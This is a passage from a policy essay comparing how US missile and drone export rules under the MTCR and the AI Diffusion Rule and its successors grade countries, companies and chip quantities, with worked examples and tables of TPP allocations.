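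According to the essay, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of them bought from China. Nine of those 11 were non-democracies at the time. The United States supplied only one of the 18, France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period.

These figures show that American restraint did not stop armed drones from spreading. They are weaker evidence that the MTCR caused the shift to Chinese suppliers, because the United States had other reasons to refuse sales. Its 2015 drone export policy required buyers to obey international human rights law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Some of China's customers might have failed that test regardless of the Reaper's MTCR category.

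Later sales support the same conclusion. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks transfers of military drones from 1995 to September 2023. It counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of Turkey and China as competitors, but it also finds that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after relaxing its policy in 2020.

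Turkey's share further complicates the case against the regime, because Turkey has been a member since 1997. Its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, far below the Category I payload threshold. The leading seller of armed drones could therefore stay in the regime and follow its rules while selling a smaller aircraft that many buyers found good enough.

### From a speed limit to fighter aircraft

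In March 2018 the United States asked its partners to change the rule so that drones would count as Category II if they flew slower than 800 km/h and were not cruise missiles. The change would have lifted the strong presumption of denial for helicopters, airships and ordinary fixed-wing drones while keeping it for cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones.

American diplomats argued for the change for more than two years, at meetings including five of technical experts and two full plenaries, and revised it to meet objections. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, reports in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many partners supported the proposal. Others delayed, and it never reached consensus.

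On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that, for its own exports, the strong presumption of denial "will be overcome" for a subset of drones slower than 800 km/h. Officials would still review each sale, require assurances about end use and refuse to export factories.

Ford's legal argument is that a "presumption" nothing can overcome is a prohibition, and that the Guidelines prohibit only the export of production facilities. He notes that the partners had been reluctant to say when, if ever, they considered the presumption overcome, so most observers had come to treat it as a ban.

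He is right about the text on individual sales. But the Guidelines allow Category I exports only rarely, and under the new policy the United States decided in advance for a whole class of aircraft. In substance, it adopted on its own the amendment that the other members had not agreed to. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

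President Biden then went beyond drones in a memorandum he signed on 3 January 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it gives officials more flexibility to support certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners with strong export control systems". It also allows case-by-case review of space launcher exports to "select and vetted" partners. The memorandum still rules out transfers of complete production facilities and keeps the general policy against helping non-members acquire Category I military missiles.

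Van Diepen expects the memorandum to hurt American manufacturers eventually, because it allows exports that help foreign competitors. He also objects to treating missiles and space launchers differently. Western governments had long opposed space launchers in Iran and North Korea, arguing that a launcher is in effect a missile. Van Diepen warns that this argument becomes harder to make once the United States helps selected non-members with launchers while refusing them missiles.

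The Trump administration announced a further change on 15 September 2025. According to a State Department fact sheet quoted by the Congressional Research Service, officials will review requests for drones "similar to how" they review requests for crewed fighter aircraft, deciding case by case under the policy for conventional arms sales. Since the MTCR has never covered crewed aircraft, this means the presumption no longer applies to drones, though they remain in the Annex.

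The new policy also extends to faster drones. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) names General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril as the manufacturers that stand to benefit. General Atomics makes the Reaper, which was already slow enough to qualify under the 2020 policy, but Kratos and Anduril make jet-powered combat drones, some of which fly faster than 800 km/h. The speed limit, which the United States had presented in 2018 as the safeguard for advanced combat drones, was national policy for about five years.

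The United States had explicit commercial aims in reinterpreting the MTCR rules. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an unnamed American official who wanted the country to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, could be the first large beneficiary.

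In 2026 the United States also eased its rules for civil drones, but stayed closer to the old threshold. BIS's January interim rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), opened a licence exception for certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones bound for the close partners in Country Group A:5. It excludes any drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The practical effect is small, since BIS expects about 30 fewer licence applications a year. A final rule in August raised the flight time at which national security controls begin for certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours, according to *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) by the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent.

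### Flexibility or erosion

Ford defends the changes as a way to maintain the regime, arguing that institutions that cannot adapt "risk shattering". He also argues that when a rule treats a slow surveillance aircraft like a nuclear missile, the countries that follow it lose sales without keeping the aircraft from anyone. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, adds that drones stay in service for decades, so a country that buys them from China may depend on China for that long.

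Karp argues that deals with prospective members made the regime's expansion possible. South Korea joined only after winning assurances that it could keep building missiles within MTCR limits and pursue larger space launchers. Brazil joined after the United States promised technical help with its launcher. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes much further, proposing that the United States make the targeted spread of missiles and drones to friendly countries a policy aim.

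Van Diepen argues that if the United States can decide for itself that a class of Category I items should no longer face the presumption, other governments can claim the same discretion and supply America's adversaries. Dent and Rumley, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, welcome the 2025 policy but want new non-proliferation standards and safeguards to go with it.

For ballistic missiles, Karp's defence of flexibility fits the evidence better. The concessions brought in countries that then stopped or limited their programmes, and by 2012 even Russia and China no longer appeared to sell large ballistic missiles as complete systems. For drones, the critics are right that little remains of the presumption in American practice, but this matters less than it would for missiles because slow drones are easy to shoot down and unlikely to carry a nuclear weapon. The way the United States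 weakened the presumption may do more harm than the drones, because it gives every partner a precedent for changing the list without the others' consent.

### Country grades in practice

Almost every exception described here depended on who the buyer was. The Guidelines do not rank countries, but the United States has in effect sorted recipients into groups since at least 1993. One can reconstruct those groups from Van Diepen's account and the White House fact sheet.

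| Recipient of Category I exports | US practice from 1993 | Policy since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| British and French strategic missile programmes | Exports generally possible | No change announced |
| Military missile programmes of other members | Generally no support | Support possible for certain partners with strong export controls |
| European Space Agency and Japanese space launchers | Exports generally possible | No change announced |
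| Space launchers of other members | Generally no support | Case-by-case review for selected partners |
| Space launchers of non-members | No support | Case-by-case review for selected partners |
| Military missile programmes of non-members | No support, except for Israel's Arrow anti-missile system | No support as a general policy |

South Korea had what amounted to its own missile threshold, which shows that a grade could be specific to one country. In 1979 it agreed with the United States to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km. The limit rose to 300 km in 2001, when South Korea joined the MTCR, and in 2012 to 800 km with a 500 kg payload, far above the Category I threshold. These limits governed what South Korea could build rather than what others could sell it.

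The 2020 drone policy had its own ranking of countries. Ford lists what makes a country "rate higher" in an American review: strong export controls, membership of the main non-proliferation treaties and regimes (or adherence to their standards), a mutual defence treaty with the United States, service in American-led coalitions, and a good record with American weapons. He does not weight these factors or name any countries.

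The 2025 memorandum is no more transparent about who qualifies. The fact sheet does not list the "certain partners", and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the White House had not released the full text. A government that wants an American missile or launcher can read the MTCR's detailed list of controlled items, but it has to apply or ask to find out how the United States grades it as a buyer.

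## How did the AI Diffusion Rule grade countries, companies and quantities?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out ten days after President Biden signed the missile memorandum. Unlike the memorandum, it named its 18 close partners and published a limit on the AI chips that most other countries could buy. It also graded companies by where they had their headquarters and how well they protected their data centres. Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, and data-centre operators would have had until January 2026 to meet the most demanding security duties.

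### From a line around China to a worldwide requirement

BIS started with a much narrower control in October 2022. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or to certain organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign parties under special restrictions. BIS reasoned that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even a few such chips, for example to design weapons or monitor citizens, so the requirement applied to orders of any size.

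In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

Malaysia, for example, belongs to none of the D groups, so in 2024 a Malaysian company could import any number of H100s without a licence, while a Chinese company building a data centre in Malaysia needed one. A buyer that concealed its Chinese owner, or resold its chips, could exploit this difference. According to BIS, credible public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries.

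The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the most strictly controlled class of AI chip to any destination in the world. This class begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the worldwide requirement as a change from simple controls on China and a handful of other countries to a "sweeping, interventionist framework".

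The density test keeps a manufacturer from escaping the control by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, because most of these chips are made outside the United States. The 2023 country list still applied to somewhat weaker chips.

Trade would have slowed severely if BIS had reviewed every sale individually, so much of the rule set out ways to export chips without applying for a licence. Some of these depended little on country tiers. One exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming cards, for all destinations outside the bottom tier. Another allowed private companies outside the bottom tier to receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage. A factory in Mexico could therefore build servers for a Canadian customer without using up Mexico's share of chips, as long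 as it tracked the chips it received and shipped.

### The 18 partners and the embargoed countries

The top tier consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The United States was on the list too, because the rule also had to cover foreign companies operating there.

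BIS gave two criteria for this tier. The government had to have acted against diversion, and local conditions had to encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. The second criterion is hard to measure, and BIS did not explain how any country had performed on either.

Companies in the top tier could buy any number of chips under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. A German company, for example, could have ordered 500,000 H100s after signing one certificate. In it, the company promised not to pass the chips to anyone from outside the tier, not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models, and not to supply prohibited users. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's cumulative orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

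A company could use the exception only if it was both located and headquartered in a top-tier country, so a Brazilian-owned company in Berlin could not use it. The rule was less clear about a German company's data centre in Brazil. One provision gave a presumption of approval to any company headquartered in the top tier, while another capped licensed exports to Brazil. The explanatory text ties the cap to the buyer's headquarters, which suggests the German company would not have been subject to it, but a cautious exporter would have asked BIS.

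BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for the bottom tier. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the tier's members, which were Macau and 22 countries ranging from China and Russia to Haiti and the Central African Republic. Many of them had no prospect of building a frontier data centre. They were in the tier because BIS reused a list of arms embargoes, so it did not have to judge each country's role in AI.

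All other countries were in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. That seems low, since subtracting the other two tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves 153. The tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which have little in common as export risks. BIS gave them all the same quantities without trying to rank them, and companies and governments could qualify for more.

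### Small orders

The simplest way for a middle-tier company to get chips was an exception called Low Processing Performance. It allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, from all suppliers combined. A university or hospital could have met its needs this way without applying for a licence.

BIS took several precautions against abuse. It defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Suppliers had to ship directly to the recipient because using distributors would have made the chips harder to track. The recipient had to certify that it was within its limit and notify BIS when it reached that limit. The exporter had to report any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) in advance. Shipments under the exception had their own licence code, C75, in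 the US export filing system, according to *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters.

Any number of companies could use the exception, and BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap. Thirty unrelated companies could therefore have imported about 51,000 H100s together in a year, slightly more than the cap. This would fit the rule's purpose if the companies did not pool their chips, since none would have enough to train a frontier model.

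### The country allocation

A company that wanted more had to apply for a licence. BIS would review the application under a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation, a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Every middle-tier country, including Iceland and India, received the same allocation.

The allocation limited the stock of chips in a country, not yearly sales. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke or left the country made room for another. BIS did not divide the allocation among applicants, so it was in effect first come, first served. To stop companies from reserving a share they might never use, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally gave them one year to ship, instead of the usual four. It also planned to publish a running total for each country.

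Once a country had used its allocation, BIS would apply a policy of denial. This was formally stricter than the presumption of denial that China faced, but a middle-tier company could still use the small-order exception or seek approval as a validated end user.

A government could also raise its country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule did not specify what the assurance had to contain. A company could start the process by naming in its licence application the officials in its government whom the United States should contact.

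### Validated end users

The Diffusion Rule reserved the largest quantities for companies that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS had opened its validated end user programme to data centres in October 2024, and the rule divided that programme into a national and a universal version.

A national validated end user could receive chips in one named country and needed a separate authorisation for each further country. Its ceiling rose over time:

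| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | about 18,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | about 44,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | about 119,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | about 141,000 |

The ceilings equal round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS planned the schedule in H100s and then converted it. BIS aimed to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Chips under these ceilings did not count towards the country allocation, and several validated companies could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

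The rule's text is inconsistent on whether the host government had to agree. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek government assurances before approving a company. The security guidelines make a company eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement". Under the guidelines, a company that met every security requirement could still be ineligible because its government lacked such an arrangement.

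Only companies headquartered in the top tier could get universal status. A single authorisation let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new location. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

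The ratios tied expansion abroad to expansion in trusted countries. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country in that tier. If it had already reached the 7% limit in Malaysia, it would have to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each further chip it installed there.

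### Security in exchange for access

Validated companies had to meet a long list of conditions. Many came from standards that the US government applies to its own sensitive data, with an accredited outside assessor checking compliance every year. Others were specific to chips and to China:

- The core server area could have no windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
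- Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a bottom-tier country was to be refused unescorted access.
- The company could have no ties to military or military-intelligence users covered by US restrictions, including joint research.
- It had to end its dependence on advanced chips and certain network equipment from companies based in the bottom tier.
- Twice a year, it had to account for its chips facility by facility, including those it had lost, broken or resold.

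Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers, because signals from a chip that had been moved to another continent would take longer to arrive. National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers. BIS could inspect records and sites, and could revoke a company's status if it broke the rules.

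### A Malaysian order for 20,000 H100s

Suppose that a data-centre company with its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur orders 20,000 H100s. At about 15,800 TPP each, the order comes to:

20,000 × 15,800 = 316 million TPP

The exporter first classifies the chip. An H100 is far above the threshold of 4,800, so the sale needs a licence or an exception. The exporter then checks the buyer's country and parent company. Malaysia is in the middle tier because it is in neither the top nor the bottom one. If the buyer had a Chinese parent, the application would face a presumption of denial.

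| Route | Limit in H100s | Result for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for top-tier companies | None | Not available |
| Small-order exception | 1,700 a year | Too small: the order would take 12 years |
| Licence within Malaysia's allocation | 50,000 up to 2027 | Presumption of approval; uses 40% of the allocation |
| Licence within a doubled allocation | 100,000 up to 2027 | Presumption of approval; uses 20% of the allocation |
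| National validated end user | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 | Within the ceiling from the start |
| Universal validated end user | Set by location ratios | Not available |

An ordinary licence would probably suit the company best if it applied early. It would submit the purchase order, state the total TPP and expect approval unless officials found a problem. Applying early matters because other companies draw on the same allocation. If two Malaysian companies had already obtained licences for 20,000 H100s each, only 158 million TPP would remain, enough for half the order. BIS would review the rest under a policy of denial.

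The company could then press its government to seek a doubled allocation, enough for five orders of this size. It could also apply to become a national validated end user. That status would exempt it from the allocation and let it grow, but it would have to pay for the security measures and disclose its customers. If the stricter reading of the guidelines is right, it would still need its government's help.

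The Malaysian company could also rent chips from an American company with universal status. The American company could install 20,000 H100s in Malaysia if it owned the equivalent of at least 286,000 worldwide, since 20,000 is 7% of that number. The Malaysian company could run AI models on the rented chips, but it needed BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's threshold for the most advanced systems.

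### Poland in the middle tier

A Polish company placing the same order would have had the same options, although Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union. Poland is also among the close partners in Country Group A:5, but the Diffusion Rule used a new, shorter list that included only 10 of the EU's 27 members.

The rule's country tiers divided the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely. A German company that bought chips under the top-tier exception had to promise not to transfer them to a company in Poland without BIS's permission. A Polish-owned company could not use that exception even for a data centre in Germany.

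BIS did not say which of its two criteria Poland had failed to meet. Its stated concern about diversion could justify treating countries with weaker export controls differently, but without an explanation for each country, neither Poland nor an outside observer could tell what would have qualified Poland for the top tier. Under the rule, Poland could receive a larger allocation in return for assurances, but there was no published procedure for moving to the top tier.

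### The case for the rule

Training a frontier model requires thousands of advanced chips working together for months, and such clusters are large, expensive and hard to move. BIS therefore argued that keeping the largest clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion would make it harder for hostile states and terrorists to obtain the most advanced models or build their own. The dangers it cited included AI help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

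BIS also expected that keeping the largest clusters in trusted places would give it time to learn about the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the means to train that generation spread more widely. People in middle-tier countries could still use the most advanced models over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on such use.

The quantity limits can be tested against this purpose. The rule treated 10²⁶ training operations as the mark of the next generation of models, and also controlled the export of some models above that level. Assuming that an H100 achieves 40% of its rated 16-bit speed during training:

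Training time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) seconds

| Quantity | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One year's small-order exception | 1,700 | about 4.7 years |
| The Malaysian order | 20,000 | about 5 months |
| Country allocation | 50,000 | about 2 months |
| National validated end user in 2027 | 320,000 | about 9 days |

The small-order limit does what BIS intended, because no developer would spend nearly five years on one training run. BIS's case for the country allocation is less convincing. BIS wrote that the allocation would let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier, but a single company holding a country's entire allocation could reach the 10²⁶ mark in about two months. The allocation would keep that company behind the frontier only if leading developers moved to much larger clusters, as BIS expected them to by the end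 of the decade.

BIS controlled validated companies more by restricting how they used chips than by limiting how many they had. They needed permission to train models above the threshold in countries outside the top tier. Inspection and reporting are therefore essential, since the companies would have more than enough chips to train such models.

The second argument for the rule was about diversion: a worldwide licence requirement would show BIS where large numbers of chips were going and who owned them, so that it wouldn't discover a suspicious buyer in an uncontrolled country only after the sale. CSIS also lists stopping chips from reaching China through third countries among the aims the framework tried to balance. BIS cited press reports about Chinese subsidiaries but did not estimate how many chips those subsidiaries had obtained.

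Finally, the rule used access to American chips as a bargaining tool. The allocations were low enough to give ambitious companies a reason to seek validated status, and BIS said it wanted them to. Heim (2025), of the American policy research institute RAND, asked in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. That would require foreign companies and governments to value American chips enough to accept American conditions. When BIS published the rule, its list of governments that had given assurances in return for a larger allocation was still empty.

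## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded, and how are countries graded now?

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters would have had to comply. Law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". BIS promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

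### The objections and the replies

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, protested on the day the Biden administration released the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, complained that the rule ran to more than 200 pages, was drafted in secret, and would extend government control even to technology found in gaming computers. He overstated the point about gaming computers, since the rule had an exception for powerful gaming cards everywhere outside the bottom tier. His complaint about secrecy applies to most export controls, because Congress has exempted them from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. The Trump administration also put its own rule into force in November 2026 before taking comments.

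The complaint about paperwork was better founded. A middle-tier company that wanted a large data centre had to choose between several routes, and the most generous one required it to re-examine its business with China and other embargoed countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's advice to such companies, called the scheme a "global rationing system" and warned them that they were competing with other importers for their country's quota. Small buyers and companies in partner countries would not have needed a licence, but they would still have had to sign certificates and, above certain quantities, report shipments.

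Cloud companies worried more about the quantity limits. In February 2025, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, accepted the rule's security standards for data centres but asked the new administration to remove the limits on middle-tier countries. He argued that customers there would not rely on American suppliers if they could not be sure of buying more later. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, had predicted in January that the rule would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors.

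The limits did not track need. India and Iceland had the same basic allocation of about 50,000 H100s, or one chip for every 29,000 Indians and every eight Icelanders. BIS ignored population because it wanted to limit how much computing power could accumulate in any one place. India could have asked for a doubled allocation, and validated companies could have imported far more outside that allocation. But these routes all depended on American approval, so they did not give customers the certainty that Smith said they wanted.

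The European Commission objected to the tiers themselves. In a joint statement, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Polish government also protested. Even the best reply available to BIS does not explain why it divided the EU between tiers. Goods move freely within the single market, so one member with weak controls could expose the others, which would be a reason to grade the EU as a single destination.

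The Trump administration repeated several of these complaints when it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. The administration still ranks countries, however. The replacement that BIS published in November 2026 lists "downgrading the country's status" among the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion.

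### What an unenforced rule can show

BIS never refused an order because a country had used up its allocation, so nobody knows how quickly the allocations would have filled, how long licences would have taken or how many customers would have gone elsewhere. The claim that the rule would have stifled innovation is a forecast, and so is the Biden administration's claim that it would have kept the largest clusters in safe hands.

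The United States withdrew the rule four months after publishing it. The rule's ranked list of countries had angered allies before it delayed any shipments. American policy on missile technology also favours some recipients over others, but the government has never published a full ranking of them.

The rule's value as a bargaining tool also remains untested. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in the same month that BIS withdrew the rule, so either the threat of the caps or their removal could explain the agreement.

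### Eighteen months of guidance

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations long after BIS had disavowed it. In June 2026 the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the online regulations that covers AI chips, still required a licence to send the most strictly controlled class of chip to any destination, and still included the rule's licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced AI models.

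BIS enforced much less than the written regulations required. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its practice under guidance of 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026 was in substance the October 2023 system. BIS required licences only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies from Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they were located. Under the regulations as written, every Malaysian company needed a licence for H100s, but BIS did not enforce that requirement. Morrison Foerster also note that parts of the Diffusion Rule had written older BIS guidance into law, and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied.

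The May 2025 announcement also came with warnings about China. In one, BIS told cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from a D:5 country would use their chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS was already considering who used the chips as well as their shipment, though only for a narrow set of purposes.

Malaysia tried to address American concerns itself. From 14 July 2025, it required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. The article also mentions reports that Washington was drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand. BIS still included Malaysia on the list it eventually published.

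### Deals with Gulf states

The Gulf states obtained their chips through negotiation. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which use the B300 chip. Counting one chip for each, at up to 60,000 TPP:

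35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

One company thus received more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a country, and more than the 1.58 billion TPP that the rule would have allowed a national validated end user at that date.

In July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological concerns and missile concerns, and added it to A:5 alongside Canada, Germany and Japan. In the Federal Register notice, BIS cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS also cited the country's export controls and the presence of an American export control officer there.

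Leaving D:4 also changed how missile controls apply to the UAE. BIS dropped its special restrictions on items for use in Emirati rockets and drones that can fly 300 km or more. Exporters may now send a missile-controlled drone to an Emirati trade fair under a licence exception. Items on the missile technology list still need a licence or an exception.

For AI chips, BIS held back the main benefit of A:5. Membership of that group would normally have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

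| Recipient in the UAE | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably |
| State-owned companies and everyone else | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list |

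G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply to stay on the list. Other companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS reviews each applicant's record and ability to comply.

Under this arrangement, a country's grade has little effect on who can import AI chips. G42 can import them freely, but a hospital in the same country, the UAE, cannot. The Diffusion Rule's validated end users were also approved company by company, but they qualified by meeting published security standards. The UAE list includes the companies' names but not what each had to do to qualify.

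### H200s for China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review. According to BIS, one condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the agency published the rule.

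To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for a buyer in China |
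|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

AMD's MI325X qualifies by less than 1%, so BIS probably chose the number with that chip in mind.

The rule has no fixed cap, since it limits shipments to half of a product's American sales, as the Federal Register (2026) sets out. Suppose that Nvidia ships 200,000 H200s to American customers. It may then ship up to 100,000 to China and Macau if BIS grants the licences:

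100,000 × 15,800 = 1.58 billion TPP

The Diffusion Rule would have given Poland half as much as China's current limit for three years. This comparison makes China's treatment look somewhat more generous than it is, since Poland could have bought newer chips and would have had a presumption of approval. Still, China's limit now rises with every H200 sold in America, and it exists at least as much to protect American buyers from shortages as to restrain China.

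### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the replacement on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. BIS shared the drafting, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The new rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, its exceptions for top-tier companies and small orders, its validated end user programme for data centres and its control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, manufacturers can still use the exception that lets them receive chips for development, production or storage, and the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies to shipments to every country.

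With the worldwide requirement gone, the regulations again match the list of D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries that BIS had been enforcing. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries that had none in practice.

### Five countries with a diversion risk

Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS justifies this by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Singapore is a striking choice because it belongs to A:6, another list of partners that BIS exempts from many controls.

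Officials review these applications case by case. According to Steptoe, they consider whether the sale would harm American security or foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A careful company in Jakarta may therefore be at a disadvantage because of failings in the Indonesian customs service that it cannot correct.

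The requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in the United States. This exclusion is conditional on a monthly report, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company had to pass a security assessment before it could build freely in Malaysia, and it could place no more than 7% of its computing power there, a cap that the new exclusion does not include.

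The change puts German and Japanese cloud companies at a disadvantage. Under the Diffusion Rule, they could have applied for the same universal status as American ones. They now need a licence to install chips in a Malaysian data centre, while their American competitors do not. The American companies may not keep this advantage for long, because President Trump has recently spoken of restricting the data centres they operate abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer caution that nobody knows what policy, if any, will follow.

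The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has not set a numerical test for adding them, but it promises to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens their countries with a new licence requirement or a lower place in the country groups, as well as import restrictions, and the foreign companies involved with temporary export bans. The new rule relies mostly on threats like these, whereas the Diffusion Rule offered governments more chips in return for assurances.

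### The United Arab Emirates after November

Law firms describe the UAE's position differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the country among the destinations with a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved entities. But BIS had said in July that it would keep enforcing a licence requirement there, with the same kind of exception.

The drafting of the July rule probably explains the discrepancy. BIS had named the UAE in the regulations for the somewhat weaker class of AI chips, but for the strictest class it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. Once BIS deleted that requirement, it had to name the UAE for the strictest class too. An Emirati buyer therefore faces much the same obligation as in July, although the wording is new.

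It is less clear how officials will treat Emirati companies that are not on the list. Steptoe reports a presumption of approval for most D:1 and D:4 countries, but its bracketed note about the UAE can be read as either including or excluding it.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

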